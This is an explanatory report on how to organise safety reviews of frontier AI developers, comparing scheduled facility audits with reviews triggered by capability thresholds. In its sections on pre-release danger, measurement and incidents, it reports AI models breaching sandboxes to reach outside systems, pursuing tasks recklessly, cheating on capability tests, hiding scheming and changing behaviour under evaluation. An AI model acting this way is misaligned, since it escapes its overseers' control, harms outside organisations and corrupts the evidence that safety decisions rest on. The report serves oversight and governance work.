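# Matching safety reviews of AI research to what the systems can do, instead of auditing facilities on a schedule

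## Safety review of AI research and two ways to organise it

A safety review of AI research examines an AI developer's models, and the people, computers and procedures around them, to judge what harm they could do and whether the developer has that harm under control. The developer's own staff do much of this work, and outside evaluators, auditors and government institutes do the rest. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI systems are among the most capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so an unchanged system can drop out of the category as better ones appear.

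There are two basic ways to organise a safety review of AI research. One is to send examiners to the organisation at fixed intervals, much as financial auditors check a company's accounts every year. The other is to base the timing, depth and consequences of review on what the AI system can do. The choice matters because a developer may train and deploy a much more capable model between annual visits.

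### How a frontier model comes into being

Developers build an AI model in several stages, which overlap in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training they feed the model billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training they refine that model by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Along the way they save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which are working models that someone can run, test or copy.

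The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat interface, content filters, web access, or the "scaffolding" that turns a model into an agent that can plan and use tools. After that, it deploys the whole system to customers or its own staff. Updates continue after deployment, so a product's behaviour may change within months even if its name stays the same.

Developers usually deploy a model to their own staff before releasing it publicly. Internal use means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) also count internal versions of public models that have extra abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude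 Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Delaney and colleagues think these periods have probably shortened since GPT-4. Outsiders often do not know how long they last, and some models may never be released.

Developers increasingly use these models to build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes companies' growing reliance on highly capable models for internal engineering and AI research, and a lack of public information about it.

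### Why danger can arise before release

METR, a research nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release is not enough for AI, though it is for most products. A car's crash test can wait until the design is nearly finished because an unsold car is unlikely to hurt many people. But thieves may steal an unreleased AI model, and employees may misuse it. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test shortly before release comes too late for employee misuse or unintended goals, and does little about theft.

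METR also noted that a company can end the risks from a model's use by withdrawing it from the public or telling staff to stop using it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). METR called pre-release testing probably necessary, but objected to treating a model as safe until release day.

Conditions inside a company can increase the risk. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. A model that helps produce training data or grading software for its successor could corrupt that successor, and the damage could build up over generations before anyone noticed. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe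 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often fix problems once they become publicly visible, and that internal deployment has no such outside check.

By 2026, OpenAI models had got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

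Earlier testing might also make it easier to catch a model that schemes, or covertly pursues its own aims, because the model may be worse at hiding this halfway through training than at the end. Apollo Research treats this as an open question. If scheming is no easier to detect in intermediate versions, testing them adds little to the chance of catching it, and if a model hides it well throughout training, neither method works.

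### Evaluation, audit and review

Some evaluations of a model measure its capability, meaning what it can do when it tries. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, for example by testing how it responds when a user asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. A model may be able to help with a cyberattack but refuse every time a tester asks, so a reviewer who has seen only the refusals does not know how much harm the model could help cause if it complied.

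An audit checks claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Suppose a developer reports a low score on a test of hacking ability. An evaluator runs hacking tasks and produces a score, while an auditor checks whether the developer ran the test it described on the model it later deployed, and whether it responded to the result as its own policy required.

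Review is the wider term, covering evaluations, audits and less formal scrutiny, such as outside comment on a developer's risk report (its periodic account of its models' risks and safeguards). The field uses these terms loosely, which can mislead. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, whereas OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines "third party assessments" as evaluations of models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. So when a company announces that outsiders have assessed its new model, they may have examined only the model.

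Auditors need a standard to check against. For frontier developers this is often the company's own safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or review. METR's (2025) template for such frameworks also has headings for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers, security measures, independent external assessors and the people responsible for each risk.

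The companies wrote these rules themselves and kept discretion over when to use outside evaluation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote all three frameworks on this point. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Auditors also do not yet have a settled professional standard for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026.

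### Two forms of review compared

A periodic facility audit examines an organisation's sites, controls and procedures at fixed intervals. On-site examination is routine in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In AI, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

Capability-matched review is review whose timing, depth and consequences depend on what the AI system can do. No existing programme uses this name. Several recent proposals converge on the approach, but most cover only part of it.

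| | Periodic facility audit | Capability-matched review |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | The organisation: its sites, controls, procedures and records | The AI system, and the safeguards that its abilities make necessary |
| When | On dates fixed in advance, such as once a year | When an agreed measurement or event makes a review due |
| How deeply | As far as the audit standard or contract provides, whatever the model | Further as abilities grow, with more access and more independent checking |
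| What follows | A certificate, or a list of faults to correct | Stronger safeguards, limits on use, or a halt until the developer has dealt with the risk |

Suppose auditors visit a developer every January, and in March tests show that its new model can find and exploit software flaws without help. Under the annual schedule, the developer gives the model to its engineers, and the next audit is still ten months away. Everything in the January report may still be true (the access lists are in order, staff follow the code-review procedure), but the auditors judged those controls against a weaker model. Under capability-matched review, the March test result triggers a new review. Reviewers check whether the company's monitoring could catch this model misbehaving, and the engineers wait for the answer before using it. If the developer instead spends the year making an old model cheaper to run,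 the January auditors still come, but capability-matched reviewers have much less to do.

The proposals cover different parts of matching reviews to capability. On timing, Delaney and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, holds that the right mix of outside assessments depends partly on how close a model is to capability thresholds. On depth, Brundage and colleagues argue that the standard of analysis should rise in proportion to capabilities. The consequences of a review come mostly from the safety frameworks, which already attach safeguards to levels of ability.

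### Who carries out reviews

Developers' safety teams run most of the evaluations. They know the systems best, but they work to the company's release dates, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or approve a model early. Internal auditors are company employees with some independence from the product teams. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues consider that too little independence for outsiders to rely on by itself.

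Four outside evaluators recur in the literature. METR assesses whether AI systems could escape human control. According to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it also assesses how much AI is speeding up AI companies' own research. Apollo Research looks for scheming. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says its aim at OpenAI is to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Redwood Research works on methods for controlling AI systems even if they are untrustworthy, and it joined METR in investigating the Hugging Face incident. SecureBio tests models for biological dangers, including versions without the usual safeguards. Some of these groups have begun embedded assessments, in which outside reviewers get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and records.

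Standards bodies write the rules for evaluators, and they are new to this field. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

Governments test models themselves, through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Governments also make laws and agreements. Six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its commitments include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since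 agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### What should set the timing

A developer or a regulator can use both forms. Brundage and colleagues propose doing so, with the timing of checks based on how quickly their subject changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes daily, such as the behaviour of a model that customers use over the internet.

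The dispute is over which form of review should determine the timing and depth of scrutiny, and which should supplement it. METR (2025) planned periodic assessments of each company as a whole rather than of a single model. It then ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This approach has considerable advantages. Everyone knows the date in advance, and a company cannot delay the review by disputing a test score. Examining several companies over the same weeks also makes them easier to compare. Some of the risk also belongs to the organisation. For example, no test of a model will show whether a company's monitoring covers every internal deployment.

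One argument against auditing on a schedule is that AI changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous outside assessment of internal AI use, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They accept periodic reviews with event-triggered follow-up only as an interim arrangement.

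Matching reviews to capability depends heavily on whether anyone can measure capability well enough to set a schedule by it. A review triggered by a certain test score will start late if the test understates what the model can do, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Krywko reports an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models changed their behaviour according to whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, which makes such shifts harder to spot. Even with perfect tests, someone would have to decide how large a gain in ability calls for a new review, and Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on this yet.

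## How periodic facility audits work and why their findings age

Internal auditing has been an organised discipline since the 1930s and is now routine at listed companies, banks and public agencies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal audit methods would apply to a frontier AI developer. Internal auditors report to the company's board, so that the managers they examine do not control their conclusions. A company can hire outsiders to do some or all of this work. An independent external auditor follows much the same steps, but a law, standard or contract determines more of what it examines.

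### The audit cycle

An audit cycle starts with a risk assessment. The auditors read the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework, list the ways serious harm could occur, and rank each by likelihood and impact. They draw on records of past incidents, near misses and test results. In an illustration by Gomez and colleagues, a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using the model and the theft of the model's weights by a state each score 15. A test that fails to reveal a dangerous ability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8.

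The auditors then trace how each harm could happen and mark the points where a control should stop it. For the cyberattack, the controls they could audit include the test that should reveal the model's hacking ability before release, the filter that should block harmful answers, the monitoring that should detect misuse, and the team that should respond.

The chief audit executive, who heads the audit function, turns the list into a plan for roughly the next twelve months, and the board or its risk committee approves it. In a sample plan from the same paper, auditors spend the first quarter on the company's tests for hacking ability (100 days of work), the second on its safety filters (another 100) and the third on incident response (80). They would therefore reach the incident response team more than six months after ranking the risks.

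During fieldwork, the next stage, the auditors interview staff, read procedures and logs, and follow real cases through the system. They check whether each control would work if followed as designed, and whether people and machines follow that design in practice. Checking the second requires much more access to the company. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that the company had documented its procedures but systematically failed to follow them.

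In their report, the auditors state how much confidence their evidence supports. "Reasonable assurance" means they had enough suitable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. If they did less work or could not see important records, some audit standards let them offer "limited assurance" instead.

Managers have to fix the faults that auditors find, a stage called remediation. Suppose the auditors find that the company deletes records of suspicious conversations before its investigators can use them. They rate the fault as medium and recommend keeping the records for 90 days. Management replies with a deadline and the name of the team responsible, and the auditors later ask for evidence that the team has made the change. The fault remains until the team makes that change, even though the board already has an accurate report of it.

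### How often auditors return

High-risk areas usually get an audit every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years, and low-risk areas every two to three. These intervals are customary, and the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, does not set them. It does require auditors to repeat the risk assessment behind their audit plan at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing the plan every quarter.

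Revising the audit plan mostly takes the chief audit executive's time. Repeating an audit takes much more work. Auditors spend weeks on preparation, fieldwork and writing, and engineers and safety staff have to put other work aside to answer their questions. Few industries audit the same area more than once a year, even where the risks are high. For urgent matters, auditors can carry out a narrower "rapid assurance" review in six to eight weeks. Companies can also automate some checks and run them continuously, for example to confirm that a system still records every use of a model, but somebody then has to check that the automated checks work.

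### What certificates cover

AI developers already publish the results of some periodic audits, mostly as security certificates on web pages called trust centres.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, auditors check that it identifies threats to its information, chooses controls against them, assigns responsibility and reviews the results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires a company to set policies, define roles, assess risks and assess how its AI systems could affect people. Both certificates normally last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

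SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, although people often call it a certificate. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

These audits are relevant to some of the most serious AI risks, since a company that controls its accounts and logs badly will struggle to protect its model weights from theft. But none of the three requires auditors to measure whether a model can help build a weapon or evade its overseers, or sets a level of ability at which a company must stop. The company also chooses which products, offices and systems to include, so a certificate may cover the public chat service and leave out the research computers.

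Both ISO standards require a company to reassess its risks when it plans significant changes. But the company does this itself, and the certification auditor may not look at the result until the next visit. A developer could start using a much more dangerous model without immediately losing any of the three documents. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance yet covers company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

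### The arithmetic of ageing

Suppose a developer's AI doubles in capability every *d* months and auditors come every *T* months. Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between audits. If *d* is six months, capability grows fourfold (2^(12/6)) between yearly audits and about 1.4-fold (2^(3/6)) between quarterly ones.

The report also takes time to write. If it arrives *L* months after the auditors collected their evidence, its findings are *L* months old on arrival and *T* + *L* months old just before the next report replaces them. Their average age is therefore *T*/2 + *L*. With yearly audits and a two-month delay, the findings are eight months old on average, and capability grows about 2.5-fold in that time. At their oldest they are fourteen months old, and capability has grown fivefold.

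More frequent audits help, but the delay limits how much. Quarterly audits with the same two-month delay reduce the average age to three and a half months, two of which come from the delay. If a board never wanted to rely on evidence older than one doubling time, the audit interval plus the delay (*T* + *L*) could not exceed the doubling time (*d*). With the figures above, the board would need an audit every four months. If capability doubled every three months, it would need one every month, which is hardly possible when a single audit takes several weeks.

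### Measured doubling times

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, doubles roughly every six months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The research group puts the plausible range at four- to sixfold a year.

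Training compute is only a proxy for capability. Developers find ways to get more capability from the same compute, and they can improve a model after its main training or give it better tools. Doubling the compute also does not make a model twice as good at any given task.

The length of the tasks that AI can finish is a more direct measure. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of software tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days. For models since 2024 alone, it doubled every 89 days, though METR gave no range for that figure. Since 2019, it has doubled every 196 days.

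The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does something similar for cybersecurity tasks, but requires an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. An audit schedule based on the November estimate would have needed revising within three months.

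Putting these doubling times into the formula gives the following growth. The last column shows how much capability has grown after eight months, the average age of a finding.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6 months | 1.4× | 4× | 2.5× |
| Training compute since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 1.5× | 5× | 2.9× |
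| Length of cyber tasks since late 2024 (AISI) | 4.7 months | 1.6× | 5.9× | 3.3× |
| Length of software tasks since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 1.6× | 6.9× | 3.6× |
| Length of software tasks since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 2× | 17× | 6.7× |

The figures in the lower rows are less exact than they look. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and estimated how long the others would take.

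The best models have also become too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. At AISI, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest cyber tasks on every attempt, so the institute could not tell where the model would start to fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, which made its results harder to interpret (METR, 2026). Its measured task length was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as success. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

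Other measures do not double. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The earlier rate for models without step-by-step reasoning was 6 points a year. Progress on this index has therefore sped up too, but describing a gain on it as "fourfold" would be meaningless.

The formula can therefore show roughly how far a model has moved since the last audit, but not whether a particular finding is still true. Some findings hold through several doublings, while others fail suddenly when a model becomes able to do something that a control assumed it couldn't. For example, if a company's monitoring depends on a model being bad at hiding its actions, that part of the audit is sound only until the model gets good at hiding them, which may happen within one release.

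### Other causes of lag

Even a model that improves slowly can gain capabilities that its auditors have not assessed. Gomez and colleagues found that current external assurance largely does not cover the risks of using models internally before release. They also doubt that auditors can examine every unreleased model in depth, because developers change these models so quickly.

A model can change while keeping the same name. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had solved before. An auditor who had marked "Mythos Preview" as reviewed after the first test would have missed this improvement.

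The company and its adversaries change too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. In November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues use this shift to show how an audit plan can go out of date before the auditors finish carrying it out. They also note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth like that creates teams that didn't exist when the auditors drew up their list, and new teams may not follow the old procedures.

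A frontier model often has no single site that an auditor can inspect. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several computing clusters. Developers also rent much of their capacity. The cloud company then controls the building, the machines and its own employees' access, while the developer controls the software and the accounts. Each company may have its own auditors, who come at different times of year, so a conclusion about the whole system is only as recent as the oldest audit it relies on.

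Training itself takes up more of the year than it used to. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach nine months by around 2027. Even a run of that length could begin after one yearly audit and finish before the next. (Epoch AI thinks that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, so growth in compute may slow after that unless developers add chips faster.)

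Predictable dates also give the company time to prepare. A developer that expects auditors in January can clean up its access lists in December and put off a risky internal launch until February. Some of this preparation is useful because it fixes real faults, but it also means the auditors see the company in better order than usual. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that rely on confidential information. Unannounced reviews, or reviews that follow an event, give developers less opportunity to prepare or to influence the assessment.

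### Which findings age fastest

Gomez and colleagues divide an audit of a frontier developer into three layers, and judge that findings age at a different speed in each.

| Layer | What auditors examine | How fast findings age | Suitable timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, the tests for them, and the filters that block harmful answers | Fast | Quarterly or half-yearly for the highest risks |
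| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection of the weights, incident response | At a medium pace | Yearly for stable controls, continuous or more frequent checks for the rest |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, and who can stop a project | Slowly | Yearly |

At the model layer, users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and developers keep changing the model. A filter that stopped every attack in March may fail against a technique published in April. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and usually only when somebody decides to change them. Rules about who may approve a release can stay the same for years.

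These high, medium and low ratings are the judgement of people who know auditing. Nobody has measured how quickly findings at each layer go out of date. The order is plausible, but a governance finding can become outdated overnight if the head of safety resigns, and an access list can become outdated within hours.

The kinds of audit whose findings age slowly also reveal less about the danger. A governance audit is cheap and its findings last, but it mostly covers what people are supposed to do. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had a risk register and written policies for handling incidents, but it still failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. A system audit can establish whether the company would notice someone getting around a filter, but not how often people succeed. Auditors have to test the model to measure that, and model testing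 is the most expensive kind of audit, the most disruptive to a release, and the quickest to become outdated.

Gomez and colleagues think an audit that covers all three layers stays useful longest, because a control at one layer can make up for a failure at another. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it expires when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, a finding about a filter might hold only for a named version of the model. This would stop people from relying on an old report by mistake, though someone would still have to notice that the condition had failed and pay for a new audit.

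### The case for periodic audits

Many of the controls that keep an AI developer safe are conventional and change slowly. Staff should lose access when they leave, two people should have to approve certain changes, and the board should hear bad news. A yearly audit suits these controls, and Gomez and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for governance and for the more stable parts of the system layer. If reviews happened only when a model reached a new level of ability, a company whose models were improving slowly might go a long time without checking these controls.

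A fixed schedule also lets the company set aside staff time and lets auditors ask the same questions every year to see which faults keep coming back. Constant reviews would wear people down (auditors call this "assurance fatigue") and take safety staff away from their own work.

Sometimes it helps to stop and check everything. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could vet them, and its ordinary, continuous review had let faults build up. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these environments for about a month in April. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it reinstated them only after fixing them.

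Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 are the best recent example of a fault that a facility check could catch. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during a cybersecurity test. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

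Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered the first three incidents the company found. Anthropic had begun searching 141,006 test runs a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found all three within a day. The earliest dated from April. But the search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September. It found nothing else as serious in a wider search of about 481 million records. The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs.

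An inspector can check whether a test environment is sealed without knowing how capable the model is. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. In its September account, it wrote that it believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A competent network check in January could have prevented at least one of them, and perhaps all four if it had led Irregular to correct its other tests.

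A yearly audit might still easily have missed the fault. The fault was in a partner's environment, which an audit of Anthropic's own sites would not have covered, and Anthropic said its own security work had overlooked third-party evaluations in particular. The audit's timing would also have mattered, because each new test environment could be misconfigured.

The open connection was only part of the cause. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Six weeks later, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their task recklessly. Its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. A network inspection would not have revealed the misalignment either, although it could have kept the behaviour from reaching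 anyone outside. Anthropic now asks its outside cybersecurity testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and follows the same rule itself.

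## Setting capability levels and measuring them

A capability level pairs something an AI model can do with the action its developer must take in response. Without such levels, a developer could test its models every week and still not know which results require a review.

### How developers build a level

Developers start with a threat model, an account of who could cause a serious harm and how, and derive a capability threshold from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) includes a threat model for people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want a chemical or biological weapon. An AI model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help such people obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold concerns well-funded teams with trained staff that are developing a new kind of weapon. These teams need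 expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, so an AI model crosses this threshold if it can stand in for one of those people.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the same procedure in general terms. The company works out the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each threshold, or "critical capability level", at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe.

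Testers then need substitute tasks to measure the ability, because they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon with a model's help. They might set exam questions on laboratory technique, ask experts to grade the model's plans, or have novices do harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Every substitute leaves something out. For example, a model may explain a procedure perfectly to a novice who still can't carry it out.

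Safeguards also have to fit the threat model. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights. It needs both the classifiers and the security, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

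Safeguards take time to build, so developers also need an early-warning threshold, set low enough that they can respond before a model reaches the capability threshold. If ability doubles every *d* months, and the developer needs *R* months to run its next test and install the safeguards, the early-warning threshold should be the capability threshold divided by 2^(*R*/*d*). Suppose the capability threshold is completing tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, task length grows 1.6-fold in three months, so a developer that needs three months to respond should set the warning at 25 hours. A developer that needs six months should set it at about 15. METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not currently determine reliably when a model reaches the 25-hour threshold.

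Anthropic's policy once set this margin in advance, as a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) between a tested model and the next threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because evaluation methods were not advanced enough for such precise predictions.

Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it means an alert does not by itself oblige the company to add a safeguard.

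### Three thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Such a model could speed up the development of all other dangerous abilities, perhaps until they appear faster than developers can test for them.

Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also do so if it saw or expected "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities, automation plausibly explained much of the doubling, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even faster progress.

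Doubling the rate means achieving in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, in a normal year, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Because improvements in AI multiply, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. Suppose they spend half their time on work that AI lets them do twice as fast, and the other half waiting for experiments on a fixed number of chips. A project that took ten weeks now takes seven and a half, so research is only a third faster. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity.

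In July Anthropic excluded another case, in which AI research tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but the tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because progress had not sped up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

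The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months.

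Google DeepMind also has two capability levels for AI research. Its "acceleration" level applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Its "automation" level applies to a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost as the team.

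| Threshold | What the developer requires or plans during development | What it requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Logs of all critical AI development work, with AI checking them for problems; alignment assessments; research into stronger security | No separate condition for this threshold; its regular risk reports must explain why benefits justify risks |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
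| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards whatever the release plans, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | The same safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Security level 3, or another level it judges adequate | A safety case, also needed before high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Security level 4, or another level it judges adequate | A safety case, also needed before high-risk internal use |

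(The security levels come from a scale for protecting model weights by RAND, a US research organisation.)

The three companies would not reach their thresholds at the same time. If AI tripled the pace of progress at all three, Anthropic would reach its threshold, OpenAI would not reach its Critical threshold, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a tripling was "substantial". OpenAI's High level is much lower. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, while its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

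The companies also differ on safeguards during development. Google DeepMind requires no safeguards against misuse or misalignment for further training, even at its highest level, as long as it considers the weights secure. That leaves a gap if a model can do damage during training. OpenAI's Critical level would cover this, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not specify which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI has since had to decide in practice. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model at Critical for cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

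Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It reasoned that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it clearly leads the field and cannot yet show that it has contained the risk, or if every competitor near this capability level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

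A threshold based on the rate of progress also tends to be triggered late, because a change of pace takes months to show. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting expected as well as observed acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on expected future models.

### Measuring a capability, step by step

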